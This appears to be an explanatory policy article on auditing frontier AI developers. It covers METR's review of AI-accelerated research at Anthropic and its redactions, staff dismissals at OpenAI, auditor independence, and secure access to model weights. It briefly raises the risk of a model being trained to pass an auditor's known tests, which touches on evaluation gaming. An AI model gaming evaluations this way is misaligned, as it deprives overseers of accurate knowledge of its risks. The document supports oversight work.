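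METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

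Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment. It kept METR's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

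The explanation is plausible because details of how a company has doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to competitors. The details could also embarrass Anthropic, and readers cannot tell how much that influenced the redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why access to unredacted documents matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. There, Anthropic also called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private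 figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was therefore defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the estimate was to two.

This mattered because Anthropic's policy used a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to make the same comparison for documents published under the act.

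Readers of a financial audit do not see the evidence either. They rely on the auditor because it follows agreed standards, can lose its licence or face a lawsuit, and works under a regulator that inspects its audits. METR has a good reputation and showed some independence by criticising a company it depends on for access, but no comparable system governs its work.

### Will staff talk to auditors?

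On 9 October 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

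All three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both sides could be partly right, because an employee with a duty to talk to an evaluator could still reveal something that company policy protects. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether that happened.

After the dismissals, an engineer who knows that nobody reads the probe's alarms may wonder whether telling an auditor could get her fired. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

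The new audit laws do little to reassure a developer's engineer about speaking to an auditor. Illinois protects staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the auditor. California's AB 1405 protects only whistleblowers who work for registered auditors. Legislators could extend protection to developers' staff who report to auditors. A developer could also tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with an auditor, and let the auditor see those instructions.

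Developers have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell auditors and what auditors put in writing. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could help regulators decide what to investigate and could become evidence in a lawsuit. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If a company routed every worrying probe result through its lawyers, the auditor might never see the most important ones.

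### Who pays, and who is qualified?

Even if fees that depend on the result are banned, an auditor can still lose next year's contract by giving an unfavorable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Some professions also limit the share of income an auditor may get from one client, often to 10% or 15%, but such a limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

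Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they want an accurate view of the risk. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $1 billion or $100 billion. A levy seems more suitable for severe risks. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the act's revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that there is little evidence yet on how well such alternatives work.

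An auditor that refuses payment, as METR did, removes its financial tie to the developer but still depends on it for access. A developer that dislikes a review can decline to cooperate with the next one. A legal duty to grant access does more to reduce this dependence, though in Illinois the developer can still replace the auditor.

Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the companies. According to the California State Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in 2025 comments on California's bill that auditing was costly and still developing.

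METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, and covered one question at one company. As a rough estimate, if each of the ten matters in a frontier framework took as long, auditing five developers would take about 26 person-years annually. A field of a few hundred people could supply that in principle, but most of them already have other work and few specialise in interpretability.

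One remedy is for an established audit firm to lead and hire specialists for the technical parts. Illinois allows this, and former employees of a developer could take on narrow tasks if the auditor discloses their ties. The lead firm might then sign conclusions it does not understand, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. A named specialist could sign the findings on model internals separately, which would at least show who judged them.

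### Secrets and model weights

Trade secrets justify withholding some information from the public, but they are a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. The state could also receive the full report. Illinois requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but gives the auditor no express right to object to them. Adding the terms METR negotiated would let readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check. Where a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

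Model weights need stronger protection because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice therefore lets companies consider security when they decide what access evaluators need. An auditor can often study weights without copying them. For example, it could send its analysis code to a secure computer at the company, run the code on the model there, and receive only the scores. The arrangement should also hide the auditor's test questions from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass.

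OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using hardware designed to keep each side's information from the other. By January 2026 they had tested it only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works on the largest models, an auditor who wants to examine activations will probably have to work on the company's premises and machines, after confirming that the model there is the one the company released.
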